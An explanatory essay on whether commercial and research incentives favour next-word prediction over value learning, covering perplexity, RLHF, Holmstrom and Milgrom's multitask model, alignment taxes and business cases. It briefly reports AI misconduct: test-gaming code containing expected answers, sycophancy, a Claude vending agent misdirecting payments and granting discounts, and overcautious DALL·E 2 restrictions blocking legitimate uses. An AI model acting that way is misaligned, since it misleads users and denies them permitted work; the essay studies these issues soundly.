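# Whether commercial and research incentives favour predictive capability over value learning

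## Prediction, value learning and why incentives matter

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. Developers set those numbers by training, much of which teaches the model to predict the next word in documents people have written. Later training uses evidence about what people want from the model, such as which of two answers a person preferred. Companies and researchers decide how much money, computing power and talent to put into each kind of training. People who study AI disagree about whether the rewards (sales, investment, publications, jobs) push those decisions towards prediction and away from learning what people want.

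### Predicting the next word

The long opening stage, pre-training, runs on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "word" is close enough for most purposes. The model then receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for every word in the text and average the results. The average is the loss:

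$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(\text{word}_i \mid \text{the words before it})$$

The loss is 0 if the model gives the right word a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gives 1/2, and 4.61 if it gives 1/100, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. After each batch of text, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Nobody has to grade the model's predictions, because each document already contains the right answers.

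Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. It measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. If a model gives the right word a probability of 1/4 every time, its loss is $-\ln(1/4) = 1.39$ and its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. Raschka treats this comparison only as an intuition, since real text mixes words that are nearly certain with words that are hard to predict. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, and a model that gave equal probability to every word in a 100,000-word vocabulary would have a perplexity of 100,000. Researchers compute perplexity on text they kept out of training, because a model can lower its loss on the training text by memorising it.

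Predicting text draws on a wide range of skills and knowledge. Being able to do a sum helps in predicting its last line, and knowing that Paris is the capital of France helps in predicting the word after "the capital of France is". Predictive capability here covers both how well a model anticipates data it has not seen and the skills that come with doing so. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other methods in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He wants developers to adopt perplexity as a shared yardstick. The proposal has critics, and even the broadly favourable *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) objects that the measure leaves out all later training.

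### What a base model does for a user

Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A base model continues text, so it can respond oddly in conversation. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of France. Instead of answering, a base model might ask the same thing about Germany, since such questions often appear in lists.

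Lambert also gives a real example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong base model from Meta, correctly named George W. Bush but then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline for online gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama further, gave the same name with the dates of his two terms and stopped.

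A patient user can get good work out of a base model by writing the opening of a document whose natural continuation is what she wants, or by showing it a few examples of the task. But the model has no settled tendency to treat her words as a request, and perplexity is a poor guide to whether a model has that tendency. Raschka notes that perplexity does not directly measure factual accuracy, safety or instruction following, and that training for chat can make a model more useful without improving its perplexity on unrelated text.

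### Learning what people want

Value learning means getting a system to infer from evidence what people want or value, and to act on it. The word "value" causes some confusion because, as Lambert points out, researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) use it for a numerical estimate of future reward, while alignment writers use it for a moral or ethical principle. Value learning covers these principles as well as everyday wants, such as a short answer or a cheap flight.

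The evidence can take several forms. Suppose a woman uses an AI assistant to arrange her travel. She chooses a 10 a.m. flight over a 6 a.m. flight that costs 40 euros less. Of two draft itineraries, she says she prefers the one with fewer changes. She instructs the assistant to keep the whole trip under 500 euros. When it books a hotel beside the airport, she corrects it and asks for one in town next time.

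The assistant can learn something from each of these, but it can also draw the wrong conclusion. She may have chosen her flight because she dislikes early mornings, but she may equally have had a child to take to school or misread the price. The assistant has to guess what she wants and revise that guess as more evidence comes in. It also matters which of her wants the guess is about, because what she picks late at night while half-watching television may differ from her considered preferences, the ones she would endorse on reflection.

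Inverse reinforcement learning, an older line of research, infers the reward an agent was pursuing from its behaviour alone. Lambert regards this as closely related to the methods that chatbot developers use, although the two have developed largely separately. The developers mostly rely on comparisons.

### Preference training, step by step

Preference training further trains a model on judgements, made by people or AI, about which outputs are better. It is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make the judgements and the model is adjusted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI set the standard method in 2022 with InstructGPT. Before preference training, developers train the base model on roughly ten thousand examples of questions with good answers, using the same next-word loss as before, so that it replies instead of rambling.

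In the comparison step, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a labeller marks which one is better. Labellers compare answers because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred answer may still be wrong, only less so than the others. According to Lambert, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this step for InstructGPT.

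**Fit a reward model.** Developers take a copy of the language model and alter its last layer so that it produces a single number for each answer, the reward. They want these numbers to match the labellers' choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard piece of statistics for paired comparisons, supplies the link. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

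Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. With no gap, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the model scores A higher than B by 1 and the labeller chose A, the loss is $-\ln(0.73) = 0.31$. If she chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training reduces A's lead.

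**Train against the reward model.** The language model now writes answers to a further set of prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times (\text{distance from the starting model})$$

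A larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want. If they optimise too hard against it, they get answers that score well but aren't useful.

In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT was trained to produce outputs that labellers prefer, so the result is good evidence that the training worked as intended, but it is no evidence that the smaller model knew more than the larger one.

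Developers have since varied the method a good deal, but the logic is much the same. Some let another AI system make the comparisons, and some train the language model directly on the pairs without building a separate reward model.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so nobody needs to judge which answer is better. Lambert gives the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final figure from the model's answer and awards 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests, such as checking that a function that computes Fibonacci numbers returns 55 for the tenth. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards means sampling many answers to many problems, adjusting the model towards the ones that passed, and repeating this, sometimes hundreds of times over the same problems. OpenAI's o1 and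 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were the first models to succeed with this method, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

A good explanation of opportunity cost is clear, accurate, complete and suited to the reader. No short program can check all of that, so developers need some model of people's judgements to assess it.

Training on checkable rewards therefore does not fit neatly into either prediction or value learning. It goes beyond predicting text, and it reflects someone's decision to reward correct answers, but it involves no further inference about what anyone wants. Code that passes every test gets a reward of 1 even if it is unreadable or solves a problem its user did not have. For the question of incentives, it makes most sense to count this training as work on capability.

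### A reward model is also a predictor

Prediction and value learning seem closely related rather than opposed, because a reward model predicts human judgements. Pre-training and reward-model fitting use the same loss on different data. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed human choice, which is the writer's word in pre-training and the labeller's chosen answer in reward-model fitting.

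A reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model, so it inherits what the language model learned in pre-training. Knowledge of medicine and of how worried people read, for example, helps it predict which of two explanations of a diagnosis a patient will find more helpful. Better general prediction should therefore improve value learning, at least up to a point. The remaining contrast is between predicting the world and predicting, then serving, what people value.

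Value learning requires a model both to predict what people want and to act on that prediction, and either can fail without the other. A base model trained on millions of complaint letters may predict very well what an angry customer wants, but it won't try to provide it, because it was trained only to predict the next word. A model may also score well on its reward model while the reward model predicts the wrong thing. Lambert describes several ways this can happen. People's preferences drift and depend on how the options are displayed on the screen, and a single number has to represent many different considerations. Companies may also infer preferences from indirect signs, such as how long someone looked at a page or when she closed the tab, which are only loosely related to what she would endorse on reflection.

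More capable predictive models give developers a better tool for learning values, but someone still has to decide to use them for that and choose which judgements they will predict.

### Where incentives come in

Pre-training text already contains the answers a model is trained to predict, whereas evidence of preferences often has to come from people whom a company recruits, instructs and pays. Lambert estimates that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. Bengio and colleagues describe all training after the base model as highly labour-intensive, though artificially generated data are making it less so. A company that answers to investors will want to know what it gets for the money, and a researcher building a career will want to know whether the work is a good use of her time.

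The alignment tax is the usual term for what it takes to make an AI system aligned. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial, defines it as the performance lost, or the extra computing power, developers' time or money needed, compared with an unaligned alternative. The tax is negative if aligning the system brings a net gain. Views on how large the tax is, and who would bear it, fall into roughly three groups.

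One view is that benchmarks and markets reward predictive capability but not value learning, which adds cost, so companies and researchers will do too little of it. Others reply that customers pay for helpfulness, that preference training now determines how good a product is, and that alignment work often improves capability too. A third group agrees that the market rewards more than prediction, but thinks it rewards only a shallow substitute for value learning. In their view, this substitute wins users' immediate approval, sometimes through sycophancy (telling them what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them), but does not serve their considered preferences.

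## The case that incentives favour prediction

Companies and researchers put effort where they can show results, and results in prediction are unusually easy to show. People who expect incentives to favour prediction over value learning usually start with this argument.

### Goals that are easy to measure

The best-known version of the argument comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in part I of *What failure looks like* (2019). In his example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or it can build a predictive model of Bob's behaviour and search for the message most likely to persuade him. Both methods work because the campaign quickly gets a clear result. But if a friend wants to help Bob figure out whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, no feedback would come soon enough to separate good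 help from bad. She can't rely on trial and error, so she has to understand what she is doing and why it should work.

Christiano gives several pairs of this kind. Police can reduce reported crimes or actually prevent crime, and an adviser can relieve someone's feeling of uncertainty or increase her knowledge. People already find the measurable goal in each pair easier to pursue. He argues that machine learning widens the gap because a training algorithm can try vastly more strategies than a person can, but only when their results can be scored. He expects this to strengthen institutions' existing preference for what they can count. He also expects people to notice and repair faulty proxies for a while, until the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning and depend on trial and error guided by some other easily measured goal.

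Christiano was writing about society as a whole, but it seems reasonable to extend his argument to the budgets of AI companies, since a company's research also mixes goals that are easy and hard to measure. His example also suggests that prediction belongs with the goals that are easy to measure. A better predictor of Bob's behaviour helps the campaign immediately, but it helps Bob only if someone has worked out how to direct it towards what he would endorse on reflection.

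Jason Wei, who works on making models more capable, proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If solutions can be checked automatically, developers can turn the task into a training environment. "Proportional" is loose, since neither quantity has a unit, but Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. If he is right, tasks that are hard to verify will be solved later or will need another method.

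### Why prediction is the extreme case

Next-word prediction is about as easy to verify as a task can be, since nobody disputes what the next word in a document is. A thousand words of pre-training text supply about a thousand right answers, whereas a labeller who reads two 500-word responses and marks the better one supplies a single choice, which carries at most one bit of information.

Two conscientious labellers can disagree about whether a grieving man should get a blunt reply or a gentle one, and no document settles the matter. Some of the evidence about what people value also arrives very late. If a chatbot advises a woman to leave her job, she may not know for years whether the advice served her considered preferences, and by then the company will have replaced the model several times. A developer who needs a training signal this month will use what she thought at the end of the conversation.

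A research manager can measure progress more easily when she funds work on prediction than when she funds evidence about values. With prediction, she can watch the loss fall on text the model has not seen. With evidence about values, she may learn mainly that her labellers disagree, and even a clear improvement in their ratings would not show whether the model now serves people better. Even if she cares a great deal about users, she may still find the prediction proposal easier to defend to whoever approves her budget.

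Developers can partly get around this by using slow, expensive measures sparingly. A careful study run once before release can cost thousands of times more per judgement than the feedback that training needs at every step. Such a study can reveal that a model has learned the wrong thing, but it can't supply enough data to teach the model the right thing from scratch.

### A worker with two tasks

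Economists had worked out the effect of measuring only part of a job long before today's chatbots. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a flat salary because they expected teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. Earlier models of incentive pay could not represent the opponents' worry because they gave the worker only one task.

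In the two-task version, a worker chooses how to divide effort between task 1, which the employer can measure with some error, and task 2, which the employer can't measure at all. The employer benefits from both tasks, and the worker bears the burden of the effort. The worker receives a salary plus a bonus $b$ for each unit of measured output. The worker dislikes risk and the employer is indifferent to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume, unusually for such models, that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat salary, including some of each task.

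Take a research team at an AI company. The figures here are invented. On a flat salary the team spends 50 days a quarter on predictive capability and 50 on value learning. Each day on capability raises a benchmark score by one point on average and is worth \$2,000 to the company. Each day on value learning is worth \$5,000 but doesn't affect the score. Let $x$ and $y$ be the changes in days on capability and value learning. The strain of departing from the usual pattern costs the team, in dollars,

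$$50(x^2 + y^2) + 100\,s\,xy$$

where $s$ is positive if the two tasks compete for the team's energy and negative if work on one makes the other easier.

The company now offers \$1,500 per benchmark point. The team adds days on capability until another day isn't worth the strain, and adjusts its value learning accordingly. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $y = -sx$ and $1{,}500 = 100x(1 - s^2)$. If $s$ is 0.5, then $x$ is 20 and $y$ is −10.

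| | Days on capability | Days on value learning | Change in value of the work | Change after the team's extra strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | 50 | 50 | none | none |
| Bonus, tasks compete ($s = 0.5$) | 70 | 40 | −\$10,000 | −\$25,000 |
| Bonus, tasks help each other ($s = -0.5$) | 70 | 60 | +\$90,000 | +\$75,000 |

The bonus payments don't appear in the last two columns because they only move money from the company to the team. The benchmark score rises by 20 points in both bonus rows, so a manager who looks only at the score can't tell a scheme that loses \$25,000 from one that gains \$75,000.

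Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for the general case:

$$b = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on each task. The $C$ terms describe how the cost of a little more effort on one task changes with the effort already going into either task. In the denominator, $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement; both shrink the bonus. In the numerator, $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the number of days of value learning that each extra day on capability displaces, which is $s$ in the example. The numerator is therefore the value of a day on capability minus the value of what it displaces. For a team that doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is $2{,}000 - 5{,}000 \times 0.5$, or −\$500 a point. The company would do best to charge the team for benchmark points,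 and a flat salary is much closer to that than the \$1,500 bonus is. If the tasks help each other, the best bonus is \$4,500.

In a more extreme case, a worker can shift effort freely between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the result is worthless without some effort on the unmeasured task. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all the effort away from the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this case pays no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

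### When effort is not drawn away

Value learning can survive a reward for benchmark scores if work on prediction and work on value learning help each other. This is plausible to some extent in AI, because progress in prediction tends to improve reward models too. But the two kinds of work also compete for the same chips and researchers' time, and the model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

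The other condition is that buyers can observe the second task. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully. They explain building contracts the same way. Commercial contracts commonly reward finishing on time because the buyer can specify and check the quality of the work. Home remodelling contracts rarely do, although delays are frequent and miserable, because a homeowner who rewarded speed might get rushed, bad work.

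Customer demand for both things is not enough to satisfy either condition. The formula for the best bonus includes how work on one task makes the other harder or easier for the worker, but not how the tasks interact in the finished product. Even if a company knows that its chatbot needs both broad knowledge and a good grasp of what users want, its staff will neglect the second if it rewards them only for the first.

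An employer can keep rewards for measurable tasks from drawing effort away from other tasks. She can pay flat salaries, or give the measurable tasks to one person and the others to someone else, which Holmstrom and Milgrom find is the better way to divide up jobs. An AI company can likewise set up a separate alignment team and judge it differently. The case for pessimism is stronger for the industry as a whole, where customers and investors pay for what they can see and no employer can reduce those rewards. Even a company with a separate alignment team has to decide how many chips the team gets.

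### Objections to Christiano's argument

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), thought that Christiano's fears did not fit the large literature on employers and agents. Economists have found that employing agents gets harder when agents can hide what they do, when outcomes are noisy or when agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that cleverer agents are worse, other things being equal. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses in those models are modest. As an example, Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be better off choosing stupid advisers.

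Christiano replied that his scenario doesn't require unusually large losses on each task. People could become richer in absolute terms while AI systems gained a growing share of influence over the future. Economists have also seldom modelled an employer who reasons less well than the worker, as in Christiano's scenario, though Hanson says the few such models show no huge losses either. Most of this dispute doesn't affect the argument about how research effort is allocated. Hanson denies that the result would be a catastrophe, but not that people neglect what their employers fail to measure, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's result comes from the literature he cites.

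Another reason for doubt is that people given a powerful optimiser can notice that it is optimising for the wrong goal and stop using it. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) describes how George Dantzig, who invented a fast method for solving a large class of optimisation problems in the late 1940s, used it to plan his diet. He carefully gathered the data and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds, he gave up and ate sensibly.

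Dantzig, however, could see the mistake before he ate anything. His diet met the second of Holmstrom and Milgrom's conditions almost perfectly, because he both set the goal and would have had to drink the vinegar. A chatbot that gives slightly too much reassurance to people with bad business plans makes a mistake that is harder to spot, and its users may rate it highly. The precedent is reassuring about errors that buyers can recognise, but it is little evidence about other errors.

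More capable AI might also depend less on measurable goals. People can follow a vague instruction in an unfamiliar job without a score for every step, and a sufficiently general AI system might learn to do the same. If so, progress in prediction would gradually close the gap that Christiano expects it to widen. He replies that training may not distinguish a system that follows the spirit of an instruction from one that does whatever the person giving it would rate highly. The two behave alike except where the rater judges badly, and there the second may score better. This seems to me the most important of the disagreements for value learning, and settling it will take evidence about how trained systems behave in situations their training did not cover.

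Pursuing measurable goals may also be unprofitable. A firm that maximises this quarter's revenue can go bankrupt, and one that maximises sign-ups can lose its customers a year later. Christiano answers that money, users and survival over many years are also easy to measure. That is fair, but it changes what the argument predicts. A company that plans for the long term will invest in whatever keeps customers coming back, so it will neglect value learning only to the extent that customers can't tell it is missing.

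### Value learning as a costly extra

Besides rewards, the argument concerns what companies give up to align a model, which is called the alignment tax. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, divides it into a performance tax (the model gets worse at something), a development tax (the company spends money and researchers' time) and a time-to-deployment tax (the product comes out later).

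Researchers had usually measured the performance tax by the drop in benchmark scores after alignment training. Leike suggests converting this drop into computing power, which has a price. Suppose the aligned model does worse on some task, but matches the original if it writes two answers and keeps the better one. It needs twice the computing power for each request, so the tax is 100%. If the model instead needs the best of four answers on only 10% of tasks, it uses on average $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$ times the original computing power, so the tax is 30%. Leike gives 40% because he multiplies 10% by all four answers, although his two-answer example counts only the additional one. More generally, needing the best of $n$ answers on a fraction $f$ of tasks gives a tax of $f(n-1)$.

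The conversion assumes that extra attempts can recover the lost performance and that something can pick out the best attempt. Both are often true when a program checks the answer. But if the aligned model has lost an ability altogether, no amount of extra sampling will recover it, so the tax has no finite value.

Leike guesses that InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that went on things like software, labellers and researchers' time, which cost about the same whether the model is large or small. The share could therefore shrink as base models become more expensive, although companies may choose to spend more on aligning a model that cost more to build.

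The delay came from steps that had to be done in order, from collecting prompts through training the reward model to human evaluation. These steps took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing code and data. He warns against extrapolating from this, because the existing methods will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and the methods that replace them will need new infrastructure.

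Leike thinks that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. Customers who use a model through an API can easily switch supplier, so a company that charges 10% more for the same work could lose many of them in the long run. He gives no data for the figure, and his argument assumes that rivals have base models of roughly equal ability. A company whose model is well ahead could absorb the tax and still sell the better product.

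Leike does offer one suggestive case. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety measures that interfered with some legitimate uses. Two rivals with fewer restrictions, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more popular, though Leike acknowledges that the products differed in other ways too. The case also fits value learning poorly, since a system that better understood what its users were trying to do might have interfered with fewer legitimate uses.

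The tax matters much less where aligned systems don't have to win customers. Leike's example is AI that does alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without the tax, a tax of 1,000% raises the share to only 11%. He also reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, so the performance tax was negative for the uses they cared about.

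Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, drew a similar distinction in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), before InstructGPT existed. An AI system can compete on performance, cost or date, meaning how soon someone can build it. He rated value learning as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but not very competitive on date, because he expected it to be harder to get right than other approaches to alignment. Once it worked, he thought, it could be added to the best existing systems with little sacrifice. He called these ratings "hot takes", so they are limited evidence, but they do count against describing value learning as expensive, because he saw delay as its main disadvantage.

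How much delay matters depends on the kind of race. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, Kokotajlo expects cost and performance to decide which designs win, and value learning should do well. If one project's system suddenly begins to improve itself very fast, the outcome depends almost entirely on who finishes first. He writes that a project would then lose if its system took 100 days longer to build, even if that system were twice as capable and half the price. The three months Leike gives for a practised team is nearly as long, and it covered preference training with an established method, on tasks that people could still judge.

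## The case that value learning pays for itself

A company will accept a three-month delay if customers pay enough extra for the resulting model. People who reject the pessimistic view think customers will. They make one claim about demand (people pay for systems that do what they mean), one about product quality (once rival models predict about equally well, preference training decides which is better to use) and one about joint production (methods invented for alignment also raise capability, so companies adopt them without being asked). Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own test.

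### Customers want systems that do what they mean

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argued that there was demand for value alignment years before companies sold chatbots like ChatGPT. He wrote in conference slides that even systems well short of superintelligence need it if they work around people, and that the economic incentives are strong (Russell, 2017). He asked whether all mistakes by photo-labelling software are equally serious. A programmer who counts errors treats them as equal, but a user may laugh when the software calls her terrier a spaniel and be furious when it calls her daughter an ape.

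Russell's better-known example, from *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), is a household robot whose owner is late home from work. The children are hungry, the fridge is empty, and the robot hasn't learned that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value, so it cooks the cat for dinner. Russell thinks one such incident would end the domestic robot industry, and that manufacturers therefore have a huge incentive to get values right long before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. His *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* adds that a digital assistant is plainly more useful if it adapts quickly to its owner's complex preferences.

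Russell's claim that a robot cooking the family cat would end the domestic robot industry is probably too strong, since car makers have survived much worse. The argument requires only that the manufacturer lose more in sales than it would have spent teaching the robot about cats. Russell's robot fails because it can't predict how the family will feel. A present-day language model would predict that easily, so the family would now mostly be paying for a robot that acts on the prediction.

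Base models have the same gap between capability and helpfulness. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike expected most customers to still prefer InstructGPT even if OpenAI used much more computing power on the base model's answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that human feedback makes a model easier to use, so people more often get what they want on the first try. Both men worked for OpenAI, which sold these models, so they had a commercial interest in these claims, but they could also see what customers chose.

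Anthropic offers the most prominent business case. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it emphasised commercial products too much, yet *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that they soon found "synergies" between safety work and sales to businesses. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's Americas operation, says many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they asked. Salesforce's clients in finance and health care pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic reported \$3.1 billion in API revenue to investors, against \$2.9 billion for OpenAI.

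But Kahn also writes that Claude won business customers largely by doing better at tasks they care about, especially coding. A software company that chose Claude for coding might have done so regardless of how much Anthropic spent on safety, so the revenue figures don't show how much customers pay for alignment.

The demand claim is stronger for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using other software. Some supporters think misbehaviour is the main obstacle to selling them. A chatbot that misreads a request wastes a minute of someone's time, but an agent with access to a company's files can leak customers' personal details, or write a program that passes its tests only because it contains the expected answers. Employers gain nothing from an agent that is merely engaging, and supporters expect the largest revenues to come from agents that do office work.

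Kahn describes an early trial in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the vending machines in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude told people to pay into an account that didn't exist, stocked tungsten cubes and gave all Anthropic staff a 25% discount, although nearly every customer worked there. No shop owner would pay for an agent that did this, and any owner would notice the problem as soon as they checked the accounts.

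If the demand claim is right, customers offered a base model and a preference-trained version of it at the same price will choose the trained version for most work. They will also pay more for it, and companies will spend money fixing what customers complain about. If buyers regularly put up with a less obedient model because it scored higher on benchmarks, that would be evidence against the claim.

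### When rival models predict about equally well

The quality claim goes further, because it compares preference-trained models with one another. Suppose three companies train on much the same text with similar numbers of chips, and their base models have nearly the same perplexity. A customer trying all three will notice other differences, such as whether the model asks a sensible question when her request is ambiguous and whether it stops when the job is done. Preference training shapes this behaviour, and Altman says it takes "remarkably little data". One of these companies might therefore gain more from better judgements about outputs than from another enormous pre-training run.

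Supporters of this view argue that companies have already worked so hard on benchmark performance and running costs that the next improvement in alignment may be easier to find. This can be true even if a breakthrough in performance or cost would usually be worth more than one in alignment. The argument matters most to companies that can't afford the largest training runs and have to compete on something else.

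Buyers seem to notice differences in quality. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had used only OpenAI's models in its office assistant. Kahn reports that it switched after finding that Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. But the switch doesn't show whether Claude's advantage came from preference training, pre-training or checkable rewards, which are well suited to spreadsheets.

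Similar models may also end up competing on price. When Kahn wrote, Anthropic's rivals were considerably cheaper, but most businesses were willing to pay more for a slight gain in accuracy. He warns that this could change as the gap between models narrows. As models become similar in predictive ability, preference training becomes decisive only if companies still differ in how well they do it.

The cleanest test would be to train one base model in several ways, sell the versions at the same price and see which one people keep using. If the quality claim is right, people will clearly favour one version, and companies will shift spending towards later training as their base models become more alike. The claim is wrong if users can't tell the versions apart or switch to whichever model is cheapest.

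### Alignment methods that also raise capability

A company might adopt an alignment method because it makes its models more capable, regardless of what customers want from alignment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capability separately, and reports that OpenAI's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. This is evidence that capability helps safety, but the joint-production claim also requires that safety work help capability.

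OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two reward models, one trained on whether the final answer to a maths problem was right and the other on whether each step was right. A language model wrote many solutions to each test problem, and each reward model picked the one it ranked highest. The model trained on steps picked correct answers more often, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

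Rewarding each reasoning step also benefits alignment, because it trains a model towards reasoning that people endorse. A reward for the final answer alone can reinforce a bad argument that happens to reach the right number. OpenAI called the result a negative alignment tax and thought it could encourage other developers to use the method, but did not know how far the result would extend beyond maths.

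*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, generalises the argument. It points out that the leading companies all adopted RLHF to some degree, probably because they could not compete without it rather than because they feared catastrophe. It quotes Anthropic researchers who wrote in 2022 that behaving in an aligned way "is just another capability". In a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% disagreed that advancing capability and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive. This shows that the view is common in the field, but it is weaker evidence than the fact that companies with money at stake adopted RLHF.

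Supporters call an investment an alignment windfall if a company expects it to raise profits within three to twelve months and also help align far more powerful AI later. One possible example is Elicit's AI research assistant, which divides a research task into small steps that a person can check, following procedures such as those for systematic reviews. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the results, so a transparent and accurate process is much of what they are buying.

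Companies can exploit only the windfalls they know about, and a company that finds one has a reason to keep it secret. Researchers who find and publish windfalls can therefore change what companies do without persuading anyone to care about the distant future.

Some supporters compare alignment to clean energy. Solar power cost about \$100 a watt in the 1970s and now costs less than 30 cents, so even people with no interest in the climate buy it. Alignment might likewise start as an expensive extra and become the competitive choice. But solar power became cheap with decades of research funding and government support, and those who draw the comparison want governments to fund neglected alignment research too. The comparison therefore gives more support to the claim that an expensive extra can become profitable than to the claim that companies will make it profitable on their own.

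A reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected that a technique can improve capability without removing the trade-off between capability and alignment. Labellers in RLHF may reward answers for being helpful and for being harmless. If a company told them to reward only helpfulness, the model might well become more capable. Similarly, an agent that checks whether a plan is both effective and ethical takes slightly longer than one that checks only whether it is effective. The essay's defenders replied that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model, and that this difference goes far beyond refusing some requests. Both points can be true, because RLHF can improve capability overall even if training for harmlessness reduces it.

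If the joint-production claim is right, developers with no particular interest in safety will adopt methods invented for alignment, and their models will then do better on tests unrelated to alignment. The claim fails for any method whose alignment component a company can remove without losing the gain in capability.

### What preference training has to earn

A rough calculation with invented figures shows about how much extra revenue preference training needs to bring in. A company has spent \$1 billion on a base model. Sold as it is, the model would bring in \$2 billion over the 20 months before the company replaces it, and each dollar of sales costs 50 cents in chips and electricity. Preference training would add 10% to the development cost, or \$100 million, which is within the 5–20% Leike guessed for InstructGPT.

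If customers respond by using the model more at the same price, the company keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar. It needs \$200 million in extra revenue to break even, a rise of 10%. In general,

$$\text{break-even rise in revenue} = \frac{tD}{mR}$$

where $D$ is the development cost of the base model, $t$ is the fraction that preference training adds, $R$ is the revenue without it, and $m$ is the share of each dollar left after serving the customer. If the company instead charges more for the same amount of use, its serving costs don't change and a rise of 5% is enough.

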